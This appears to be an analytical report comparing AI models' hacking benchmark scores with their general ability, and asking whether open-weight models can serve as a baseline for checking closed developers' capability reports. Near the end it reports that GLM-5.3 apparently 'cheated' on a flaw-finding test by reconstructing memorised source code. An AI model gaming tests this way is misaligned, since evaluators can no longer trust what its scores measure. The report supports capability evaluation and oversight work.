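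Opus 4.8's lead over GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench is about as large as its lead in software engineering, and its lead on CTF-Archive is smaller. If we divide Opus 4.8's odds on each hacking benchmark by the PortBench ratio, we get predicted scores for GLM-5.2 of 22% on ExploitBench and 30% on CTF-Archive. GLM-5.2 scored about 1 point below the prediction on ExploitBench and about 9 points above it on CTF-Archive, so the apparent decoupling on ExploitBench disappears with this baseline. The uncertainty of the PortBench scores alone widens the predictions to 18–27% on ExploitBench and 25–36% on CTF-Archive.

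PortBench tests programming, though, which is part of hacking, so a baseline built on it also removes any hacking deficit that comes from weaker programming. GLM-5.2 seems to hack about as well as it programs, but not as well as its science score would suggest.

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a broader measure that combines nine evaluations. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives scores of 56 for Opus 4.8, 55 for GPT-5.5, 51 for GLM-5.2 and 44 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 is five points below Opus 4.8, so the two are not closely matched on this index either.

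DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, are closer. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI gave them overall scores of 800 and 749, a gap about as large as the combined uncertainty. They scored 44% and 41% on PortBench, 74% and 73% on SWE-bench Verified, and 32% each on the hacking benchmark CTF-Archive. CAISI had picked GPT-5.4 mini for a cost comparison, not for its hacking score. On these figures, hacking ability does not diverge from general ability between this Chinese open-weight model and this American closed one.

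The tie on CTF-Archive may be partly an artefact of how CAISI estimated the score. CAISI tested V4 Pro on only a subset of the puzzles and estimated its results on the rest with item response theory. CAISI doesn't say which results it used for the estimate. If they included V4 Pro's results in mathematics and science, CAISI in effect assumed that hacking ability follows general ability, which is the point in question.

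GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro are useful to compare because both are open-weight and CAISI ran both on its own servers, which removes most of the differences between testing open-weight and closed models. They score within about two points of each other on all seven non-cyber tests in CAISI's table. GLM-5.2 looks stronger in hacking, scoring 39.3% on CTF-Archive against V4 Pro's estimated 32%. AISI found GLM-5.2 ahead on its short hacking tasks and its simulated network. But GLM-5.2 also scores seven points higher on the Artificial Analysis index of general ability. It therefore has a positive cyber residual relative to V4 Pro if general ability is measured by CAISI's tests, and may have none if the index is used.

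The clearest negative residual in CAISI's tables is for an older model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI compared it in late 2025 with several other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and open-weight gpt-oss.

| Test | GPT-5 | Kimi K2 Thinking | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, exam questions | 89.8% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| GPQA, science questions | 86.9% | 83.8% | 71.2% |
| SMT 2025, mathematics | 91.8% | 93.1% | 82.3% |
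| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 63.0% | 56.2% | 42.6% |
| CVE-Bench, attacks on web applications | 65.6% | 50.5% | 42.2% |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 73.5% | 40.0% | 49.5% |

Kimi K2 Thinking came close to GPT-5 in knowledge and mathematics. GPT-5's odds of success were 1.3 times Kimi's in software repair, 1.9 times on CVE-Bench and 4.2 times on Cybench. Unlike GLM-5.2, Kimi was further behind in hacking than in software engineering. Gpt-oss did worse than Kimi on every non-cyber test but beat it on Cybench by about four of the 40 puzzles. Kimi did better than gpt-oss on CVE-Bench. CAISI's comparison included no private general test, so inflated general scores could explain part of Kimi's low residual.

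### Hacking is not one skill

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are one point apart on the Artificial Analysis index and scored similarly on ExploitBench, at 38.1% and 40.7% respectively. On CTF-Archive, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Opus 4.8 scored 48.4%. Whether the two models look equally good at hacking or show a large cyber residual therefore depends on which benchmark is used.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 differ in a similar way. They score almost the same on PortBench (80.1% and 78.0%), but Mythos Preview is 16 points ahead on ExploitBench and five points behind on CTF-Archive, though the latter gap is not much larger than its uncertainty. This is one of the better matched pairs, since PortBench is private and CAISI tested both models with their surrounding safety filters switched off. The results suggest that Mythos Preview is better at writing exploits than its programming ability would predict, but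 not better at hacking puzzles.

AISI's results show the same split. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 48.6% for Opus 4.7 on the institute's expert-level short tasks. But on the 32-step network attack "The Last Ones", Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Mythos Preview was also the only model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

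OpenAI's models seem relatively strong at puzzles, and Anthropic's at writing exploits and carrying out long attacks. CAISI's 2025 table also fits this pattern: Anthropic's Opus 4 scored about the same as GPT-5 on CVE-Bench (66.7% against 65.6%) but much lower on Cybench (46.9% against 73.5%). Because the difference recurs over two generations of models, it looks like a systematic residual between families, although it is a difference between two kinds of hacking rather than between hacking and general ability.

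Training recipes may not explain the gap. CAISI left trained refusals in place, so Claude models may have refused some puzzles. It also capped tokens on CTF-Archive but messages on ExploitBench, so a model that writes a lot in each message would be at a disadvantage on CTF-Archive.

Open-weight models seem to be weakest at long attacks. In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), the security company Irregular tested the model on three suites. GLM-5.2 solved three short technical tasks, and on others it often got as far as running code or reading protected memory. It solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, a suite of multi-stage attacks, though it often completed the reconnaissance. Irregular rated its overall cyber ability in a similar range to that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable.

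A more recent test had similar results. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, citing a November 2026 WIRED article, reports that the evaluation company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated company networks. DeepSeek's open-weight model achieved 73% of the objectives, and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model with restricted access, achieved about 81%. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another. DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of the 31 objectives in that scenario, and OpenAI's achieved 27.

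### Kimi K3 and the models it should be compared with

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's successor to the K2 models. They report that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged about 76%. The American models ran code of their choice on 20 of the 41 browser flaws, and Kimi K3 did so on none. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all of it once in ten attempts. The leading American models reached step 28.5 on average.

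Kimi K3 scores below the leading models in general ability, so these gaps are less striking than they would be between equally capable models. Artificial Analysis (2026) independently gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 on its own index. The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5* lists 60 for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest matches to Kimi K3 in general ability are the slightly older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of which CAISI had already tested on ExploitBench.

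| Model | General index | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 51 | 21.4% (24.4% in the joint test) |
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 40.7% |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 | 38.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 32.2% |

Kimi K3 trails these two models by six to nine points instead of 44. The true gap may be somewhat larger, because GLM-5.2 scored three points higher in the joint test than in CAISI's earlier one. If the new set-up would have raised every model's score by three points, the gap would be nine to twelve points.

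GPT-5.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts at "The Last Ones" and Kimi K3 in one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The absence of full exploits isn't unusual for a model of this general ability, since Lee and Brumley found that publicly available models almost never reached a full exploit.

The headline gap is so much larger because the institutes compared Kimi K3 with the American models that were best at hacking. Models picked for high hacking scores tend to have positive cyber residuals, so a typical model would look weak beside them. Measuring Kimi K3's own residual requires picking the comparison models by general score and only then looking at their hacking scores.

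A moderate negative residual remains. Benchmark-targeted tuning might explain some of it, but Artificial Analysis also ranked Kimi K3 second, behind only Fable 5, on a private test of long office tasks. Kimi K3 scored higher than Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on another test of professional work. These results make it harder to attribute all of the weak hacking score to inflated general scores, though skill at office work can also come from targeted training.

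*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3, which Irregular ran on its own hardware, as the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench task. Kimi K3 solved none of the open-ended research tasks in another suite, FrontierCyber. Irregular thinks the remaining gap to the best closed models has less to do with basic security knowledge than with reliability over long sessions. But Kimi K3's office work was excellent, and a general weakness on long tasks should have shown up there too. Long hacking sessions may need persistence that office tasks don't train, such as finding another way in after an exploit fails.

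### Did the teacher's safeguards leave a gap?

The Decoder links Kimi K3's uneven results to the data it may have been trained on. Michael Kratsios, a science adviser to the US government, had accused Moonshot AI of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable. If the company collected Claude's answers on general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, it would have collected few on advanced hacking, because Anthropic's safety filters block such requests. Kimi K3 could then match Western models on ordinary benchmarks without learning to write exploits. CAISI switched the filters off when it tested the American models, so it measured skills that an outside company could hardly have copied from their filtered outputs.

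This hypothesis rests on an accusation that outsiders cannot check, and it applies the coverage prediction about distillation to a single model. It predicts a negative cyber residual, which Kimi K3 has. It also predicts that the student will do worst on advanced exploitation, where the filters are strictest. Kimi K3 did fail at the last step of every exploit, but so does any model that isn't strong enough, because that step is the hardest.

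GLM-5.2 is a second test, if Graphistry's researchers are right that Z.ai distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Both teachers had safeguards, so GLM-5.2 should be worse at hacking than its general ability predicts. But CAISI matched it with Opus 4.6 in cyber and with GPT-5.2, an earlier model, overall, which would make it slightly better at hacking than predicted.

The evidence against the hypothesis is not strong, however. The later release date of GLM-5.2's cyber match, Opus 4.6, would prove that GLM-5.2 is better at hacking than its general ability predicts (a positive residual) only if Opus 4.6's hacking ability were typical for its date. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 performs level with Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which would make the residual negative. Irregular's comparison group for GLM-5.2's cyber ability includes GPT-5.2, the model CAISI named as its overall match.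 Taken together, these results put GLM-5.2's cyber ability about where its general ability predicts.

GLM-5.2's result may be consistent with the hypothesis, either because the model wasn't distilled, because its developers collected answers before the filters caught them, or because Z.ai filled the gap with its own cyber training. But if each exception needs a separate explanation, the hypothesis explains less than Kimi K3's result alone suggests, though it may still correctly describe part of Kimi K3's training.

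### GLM-5.3, a later version of the same base model

GLM-5.3 (August 2026) and GLM-5.2 give a cleaner comparison than any pair of models from different companies. Z.ai's own description, *GLM-5.3*, states that the two models have the same base and that all of GLM-5.3's gains come from post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Pretraining data and model size therefore cannot explain why the two differ.

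KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* gives scores for both. The odds ratio is calculated as before.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 23.8 | 28.5 | 1.3 |
| DeepSWE v1.1, programming | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 |
| ExploitBench, writing exploits | 24.4 | 54.4 | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0, command-line work | 4.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |

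KrASIA describes GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 as even larger in cybersecurity than in coding. That is true in percentage points, but measured by odds, command-line work improved more than exploit writing. GLM-5.3 therefore has a higher cyber residual than GLM-5.2 if the baseline is DeepSWE or Agents' Last Exam, but a lower one if the baseline is Terminal-Bench. The odds on Terminal-Bench are less certain because GLM-5.2 solved so few of its tasks.

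Most of these scores come from Z.ai, but other testers have confirmed the jump in hacking ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a full browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On another Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4% of 100 tasks on which GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had never succeeded. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 CyScenarioBench scenarios at least once, while GLM-5.2 had completed none.

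Accounts differ on how GLM-5.3 gained its cyber skill. Z.ai calls the skill "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected as the company scaled up post-training. KrASIA adds that Z.ai did not train GLM-5.3 as a dedicated cybersecurity model. But Axios reports that Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks to get better at finding vulnerabilities. Both accounts can be true if cyber practice was a small part of a larger programme of reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the company can say how much of the gain came from that practice.

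GLM-5.2 scored low on ExploitBench, but later training on the same base model more than doubled the score, so the low score did not reflect a fixed limit of the base. If distillation had left a gap in GLM-5.2's exploit skill, a few months of post-training filled much of it.

### Months behind the frontier and months ahead of a trend

Evaluators often express a model's cyber ability as the number of months it trails the best closed models. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, performed like the best closed models from four months earlier at all four difficulty levels. On the simulated networks, the lag was almost seven months. AISI therefore estimates that open-weight models trail closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

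CAISI's match between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 implies a general lag of about six months, which is within AISI's range for cyber. A four-month lag in hacking would not by itself show whether hacking and general capability have decoupled, because a model can be four months behind in everything.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of writing exploits, into an early version of the Cyber ECI and fitted a straight line to the best scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

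To turn such a lead into a residual, one also needs the model's lead in general ability. Suppose that cyber scores rise by v points a month along the frontier, and that a model is L_cyber months ahead of the cyber trend and L_general months ahead of the general one. If the slope from general to cyber ability matches the pace of the two trends, then

residual = v × (L_cyber − L_general).

Mythos Preview's residual is zero if it was seven months ahead in both general and cyber ability, but five months of cyber progress if it was only two months ahead in general ability. The interval is also wide, so with a general lead of four months, the residual could be anywhere from minus one to plus nine months.

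Hacking and programming ability have advanced at about the same pace across the frontier as a whole, which gives some reason to expect general capability to progress at a similar speed. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. METR's corresponding figure for software engineering was about 4.2 months, as Help Net Security reports. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI doesn't know whether that was a single jump or the start of faster progress.

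Epoch AI also distinguishes between exploiting a known flaw and finding an unknown one. It considers Mythos Preview a major advance in exploitation but is less sure about discovery. Organisations that used the model disclosed far more serious flaws than before, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. If the model's lead is smaller in discovery than in exploitation, a cyber index made mostly of exploit tests would overstate its overall lead in hacking.

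### Biology

Comparable results in biology are much scarcer. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber and dual-use biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in both fields and refused none of the tasks. The similar lag suggests that GLM-5.2 has no large biology-specific deficit. But "a few months" is too vague to calculate a residual, and GLM-5.2's deficits in the two fields could still differ by several points.

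In CAISI's biology evaluation, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a model could score high by confidently giving wrong instructions. The results are therefore evidence of the model's willingness to answer, but little evidence of its biological capability.

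*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang et al., 2026) measured knowledge and willingness separately in twelve commercial models from four families. It used item response theory to estimate each model's hazardous knowledge of chemistry and biology from four-choice questions. An automated attacker then tried over several turns to get the model to help, and a language model judged how usable the answers were.

Models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well they resisted. Knowledge rose within every family over 41 months of releases, but resistance improved in only some. Models that resisted well did not give less usable answers when they complied. Correlations among the three measures across models were weak to moderate, from 0.33 to 0.56.

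Jin and colleagues count the whole sequence, including resistance, as dangerous capability, so their finding that models with equal knowledge differ in danger is mostly about safeguards. Hazardous knowledge rose within every family, which is consistent with a link to general progress, but calculating a residual would require general scores for the same models. Four-choice questions are also weak evidence of whether a model could help with a failed experiment. Three human experts mostly agreed with the judge on which answers were worse, but the judge gave scores about 18 to 24 points higher than theirs on a 100-point scale, so its scores are better for ranking models than for measuring risk.

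The best evidence on biology in a released model is still OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini. OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing and could match them on general scores.

### Differences in how testers treat open-weight and closed models

Refusals distort some comparisons more than others. SaferAI could not finish its cyber benchmark on Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. If it had counted the refusals as failures, GLM-5.2 would have looked far more capable at hacking than Opus 4.7. In AISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused only occasionally, mostly on reverse engineering tasks, and AISI retried those tasks until the model complied.

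CAISI tested both the closed and the open-weight models without surrounding filters, so disabling them didn't give the closed models an unfair advantage. But with its filters on, the public version of Opus 4.8 will do less than its ExploitBench score suggests, while anyone can run GLM-5.2 in the form that CAISI tested.

Token limits work differently on different tests. CAISI allows one million "weighted tokens" per task on CTF-Archive and PortBench. It counts everything the model writes in full, each new piece of input at 23% and all input, including what the model rereads at each step, at a further 2%. A run with 500,000 tokens of output, 400,000 of new input and 20 million of total input uses

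500,000 + 0.23 × 400,000 + 0.02 × 20,000,000 = 992,000 weighted tokens,

which almost exhausts the budget. A model that reasons at length will reach the limit after fewer steps, even if it would eventually have succeeded.

The token limit doesn't seem to explain AISI's results for GLM-5.2. The institute found the same matches between open-weight and closed models when it raised the limit on its short tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, where GLM-5.2 stalled.

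Hosting is a problem mainly for open-weight models, because several companies may run the same weights with different software or at lower numerical precision. Artificial Analysis launched an index in August 2026 to measure how much accuracy each host preserves. CAISI ran the GLM-5.2 weights itself, in a compressed version that Z.ai also seems to use, and checked for errors by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. Kimi K3 was harder to test because Moonshot AI had not yet released the weights. The institutes could run only a selection of cyber tests on it, so they called the assessment preliminary.

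Weak elicitation may also lower open-weight models' scores, since AISI made no special effort to tune its set-up for them. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* illustrates how much the surrounding software can affect results. In a Graphistry test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 tasks and tied with some closed models' set-ups, but Claude Opus solved 35 with Graphistry's own software. In a test by the security company Semgrep, GLM-5.2 scored 39% at detecting a common access-control flaw, and two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37% and 28%. Semgrep's purpose-built system scored 53 to 61%.

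A model can score higher on a hacking test if it saw the test programs' original code in training. The company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the answer, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that remembers the original program can spot what the tester changed without recognising it as a security flaw, even with internet access cut off. Irregular has seen the same behaviour in closed models, so it wouldn't necessarily bias a comparison between open-weight and closed models, but the size of the advantage depends on how much of that code each model saw in training.

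### Why a matched pair cannot identify a cause

A pair of models can also look decoupled because someone selected it from many possible comparisons. CAISI's table for GLM-5.2 covers five models, seven general tests and two cyber tests. With one score missing, that allows 112 comparisons of two models on one general test and one cyber test. Some of these will show a tie on the general test and a clear gap on the cyber test even if no recipe has a special effect on hacking. Choosing the general measure and the pair in advance would reduce this problem, as would checking whether the gap recurs in later models of the same family.

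Even a recurring gap has several possible causes. Kimi K3's moderate deficit in exploit writing would be expected if Moonshot AI distilled a model whose safeguards blocked hacking. It would also be expected if the company distilled nothing and did less cyber training than OpenAI or Anthropic, if the test set-up suited Kimi K3 badly, or if the model's general scores were inflated. These causes can act together, and a table of scores can't show how much each contributed.

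More models would help only if the parts of their recipes varied independently. But companies that do a lot of reinforcement learning on code also tend to have more computing power, better data and stricter safeguards. The suspected distillers are all Chinese companies with open-weight models, so distillation, country and openness largely coincide in the tables, and a statistical adjustment cannot separate factors that always occur together.

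GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 come closest to a controlled experiment because they differ only in post-training. But Z.ai changed the ordinary coding training and the cyber training at the same time, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

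## Whether open-weight models give a sound baseline for closed ones

An outsider can start checking a developer's report without knowing why a model is unusually good or bad at hacking. A trend fitted to open-weight models gives an expected score, but that score is right only if closed models follow the same trend.

### The case for calibrating on open-weight models

Testers who run an open-weight model themselves can publish all the results, so the developer has no say in which tests appear. They can also elicit more from the model than they could through an interface, by fine-tuning it, removing its refusals and giving it as many tokens as their budget allows. AISI points out that others can repeat the tests later on exactly the same weights, since the provider can't change or withdraw them.

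*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models, in their current state, are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates or compares models, because developers disclose too little about them. It argues that any claim about a closed model's performance needs convincing evidence. That includes the model's general capability score, which an outsider must enter into the trend fitted on open-weight models, so calibrating on those models removes only part of the outsider's dependence on the developer.

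The paper also acknowledges that running open-weight models can take a lot of computing power and expertise. CAISI needed data-centre chips to run GLM-5.2. In practice, only government institutes, companies and well-funded research groups can fit a trend to the strongest open-weight models.

### The transfer assumption

The method assumes that open-weight and closed models with equal general scores have the same average residual, which need not be zero. If every developer inflated its general scores by six points, the trend would misrepresent true ability but would still predict closed models' dangerous-capability scores correctly.

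To see what happens when the assumption fails, take the line a + bG that models would follow if their general scores were accurate and their training had no special effect on the dangerous skill. Let r̄_open and r̄_closed be the two groups' average residuals from this line. An outsider who fits a trend to open-weight models alone gets a line shifted by their average residual:

prediction = a + bG + r̄_open

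Closed models with the same general score actually average

a + bG + r̄_closed.

Subtracting the prediction from the actual average gives

average prediction error = r̄_closed − r̄_open.

If the error is positive, the trend's predictions are too low, and a developer can under-report by that amount without standing out. A negative error makes the predictions too high, so honest developers look as if they are hiding something. The calculation also assumes that neither group's average residual changes with the general score. If it does, the two groups have different slopes, and the error grows or shrinks as the general score rises.

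Research on scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size and training, has relied on a similar assumption. As Kearns describes it, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) gives each family its own coefficients for turning scale into a few underlying capabilities, which then determine benchmark scores. One family may get more capability from the same compute than another, but models with equal capabilities should score equally on a given test. The study used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks, and did so much better than predictions based on size or training compute. That result is encouraging for the general approach, but the method uses several capabilities instead of one general score, and success on ordinary tasks doesn't show that a trend will transfer between groups that filter or distil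 differently.

### A worked example

If dangerous capability is always 40 points below true general ability, but open-weight developers have inflated their published general scores by 6 points, then an open-weight model with a published score of 80 has a true ability of 74 and a dangerous-capability score of 34. A line fitted to the published scores of such models would put dangerous capability 46 points below general ability.

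Suppose a closed model's general score of 80 is accurate and its true dangerous-capability score is 40, but the fitted line predicts 34. Its developer could report 34 and match the prediction exactly.

The error can also hurt an honest developer. Suppose another closed model has the same general score, but its developer filtered biology out of the training data, which lowered its biology score from 40 to 30. The table compares what an outsider would see in four cases, all with an accurate general score of 80.

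| Closed model | True D | Reported D | Predicted D | Reported minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, honest report | 40 | 40 | 34 | +6 |
| Unfiltered, report 6 too low | 40 | 34 | 34 | 0 |
| Filtered, honest report | 30 | 30 | 34 | −4 |
| Unfiltered, report 10 too low | 40 | 30 | 34 | −4 |

The developer that filtered its data and the one that hid 10 points look identical. Correcting the line for inflation would raise the prediction to 40 and expose the developer that hid 6 points. It would also put the filtered model 10 points below the prediction instead of 4, making the honest developer look worse. Better calibration can't distinguish filtering from hiding 10 points, because the two differ in whether the reported score is true.

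### Which way each cause pushes the error

The next table applies the same reasoning to the main suspected causes. "Too little" means the trend predicts lower scores than closed models get on average, and "too much" means the opposite.

| Cause | If it affects only open-weight models | If it affects only closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Inflated general scores | Too little | Too much |
| Filtering of hazardous training data | Too little in the filtered field | Too much in the filtered field |
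| Distillation that passes on general skill but less dangerous skill | Too little | Too much |
| Extra training on hacking, or on closely related code | Too much in cyber | Too little in cyber |
| Contamination of the dangerous-capability test | Too much | Too little |
| Refusals or weak elicitation on the dangerous-capability test | Too little | Too much |
| Weak elicitation on the general tests | Too much | Too little |

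A cause that affects open-weight and closed models equally produces no error in the comparison. Causes rarely affect only one group, so the error is the difference between the two effects. If open-weight developers inflate scores by 6 points and closed developers by 2, the error from inflation is 4 points.

A trend fitted to open-weight models probably predicts too little hacking ability for closed ones. Among released models, open-weight ones lag further behind closed ones on private tests than on public tests, which suggests that their general scores are more inflated. Kimi K3 may be an example. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that it lagged behind frontier models in mathematics as well as hacking, which fits an inflated general score better than a gap in hacking alone. Suspected distillation from safeguarded teacher models would bias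 the trend in the same direction.

Developers' decisions about release could add to this error. If companies often kept unusually dangerous models closed, the open group would have a lower average residual even if everyone used the same training recipes. Axios reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. Z.ai did eventually release them, so GLM-5.3 isn't an example of this selection, but the delay shows that a model's dangerous skills can affect release decisions. Another company might have withheld the weights permanently.

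### Unequal elicitation

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging open-weight models by the most that a well-resourced user could extract through fine-tuning, but allows a closed model to be judged as deployed, with its refusals and monitoring in place. This makes sense for deciding whether a release is safe, because users can modify only the open-weight model. But it would make open-weight scores an unsound baseline for predicting closed-model scores. Suppose fine-tuning adds 5 points to the open-weight models' dangerous-capability scores and refusals take 10 points off the closed model's score. An honestly reported score for the closed model would then fall 15 points below the prediction, even though the two kinds of model were equally capable.

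The outsider should therefore fit separate trends for open-weight models as released and after fine-tuning, and use the one that matches how the developer tested its own model. Many reports will match neither set of test conditions. CAISI tested closed models without their surrounding filters but with trained refusals in place, while a developer might publish results for a version with no refusals, or for the version it sells. Unequal effort can also cause the opposite error, since a trend based on AISI's light elicitation of open-weight models would give predictions that are slightly too low.

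The measured gap between open and closed models can also depend on a test's time limit. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives Z.ai's results from a timed test of building attacks. Mythos 5 is a restricted version of Anthropic's Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. GLM-5.3 completed 105 tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. The gap grew from 76 tasks to 117, so an outsider who measured it at two hours would understate the closed model's lead at six.

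General capability scores also differ between evaluators. CAISI notes that its results on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, tools and token budgets. It measured 89.6% for Mythos Preview, while Anthropic reported 93.9%. If an outsider fits a trend to CAISI's scores for open-weight models and then applies it to Anthropic's own figure, the prediction will be too high and Anthropic will look less candid than it is.

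### Beyond the strongest open-weight model

The closed models that outsiders most want to check are usually stronger than any open-weight model, so the trend has to extend past its data. For a straight line fitted to n models, the standard error of a prediction at general score G₀ is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (G₀ − Ḡ)² / Σ(G − Ḡ)²),

where s is the typical scatter around the line and Ḡ is the average general score. Suppose eight open-weight models average 60, with a standard deviation of 5 (so the sum in the formula is 200), and scatter around the line by 4 points. The standard error is 4.2 points for a closed model at 60 and 7.1 for one at 80. The 95% intervals are about ±10 and ±17 points. Under-reporting by 6 points would go unnoticed in both places, even if the transfer assumption held perfectly.

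The formula also assumes that the line stays straight. Published results from July 2026 suggest that this assumption can fail badly. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on Artificial Analysis's general index and 24.4% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index and 32.2% on ExploitBench. A line through these two open-weight models rises by 1.3 percentage points for each index point.

| Closed model | General index | Predicted ExploitBench score | Measured score | Error |
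|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55 | 29.6% | 40.7% | +11 |
| Opus 4.8 | 56 | 30.9% | 38.1% | +7 |
| Fable 5, tested as Mythos 5 | 60 | 36.1% | 78.0% | +42 |

Two models are far too few for calibration, and the scores come from different testers, with Z.ai supplying the figure for Mythos 5. Such differences could easily explain a few points of error, but not 42. The line was off by 7 to 11 points for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which lie between the two open-weight models in general ability. For Fable 5, only three index points above Kimi K3, it predicted less than half the measured score, so Anthropic could have reported half of its model's exploit-writing ability in July and still exceeded the prediction.

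### Many models, few families

A calibration set can contain dozens of models and still hold little independent evidence. Models in one family share data and training methods, so their residuals tend to resemble each other. If N models come from families of m models each, and residuals within a family have a correlation of ρ, the data are worth roughly

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models when estimating the group's average residual. With 24 models from six families of four, and a correlation of 0.5, that is 24 / 2.5, or about ten.

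The reference sets in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* illustrate the shortage. The eight open-weight models from late 2025 came from six developers, and the eight from early 2026 came from five: Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba with two each, and Google and Nvidia with one each. The scores were also imprecise. GLM-5.1 had an estimated cyber ability of 2.12 and GLM-5.2 had 1.73, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4, so the tests could not establish which was better.

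Even models from different developers may not be independent. US agencies allege that six Chinese companies distilled from many of the same American models. If they did, their models could share a weakness in hacking, and adding models from a seventh such company to the calibration set would make the trend look more certain without making it more accurate for closed models.

### Direct tests of transfer

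*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) comes closest to a direct test. The researchers used a language model to compare pairs of correct solutions. They calibrated this method on open-weight models, then applied it to six closed ones: Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. To make the comparison fair, they removed the reasoning from every model's solutions.

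The pairwise judgements beat a baseline that gave every model the average ability of the reference models. They did so for all six closed models, though by varying amounts, and for all eight open-weight models in the comparison. Three other methods, based on text features, numerical summaries of the text, and ratings of single solutions, did not do significantly better than the baseline for either group. The baseline is easy to beat when the targets are among the strongest models in the world, so the result shows that some information transfers between the groups but not that the predictions are accurate enough for an audit.

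The test also predicted only coding ability, and only from coding solutions. An outsider who predicts hacking from a general score has to generalize across fields as well as from open-weight to closed models. The researchers also tested predictions across fields, mostly with open-weight models. Coding solutions predicted cyber ability well, with a mean squared error of 0.33 compared with 1.39 for the baseline. Predictions from mathematics and science solutions had errors of 1.16 and 0.94, which were not significantly better than the baseline. If benchmark scores behave like these solutions, a general index made up largely of mathematics and science predicts hacking poorly, and one with plenty of practical coding predicts it much better.

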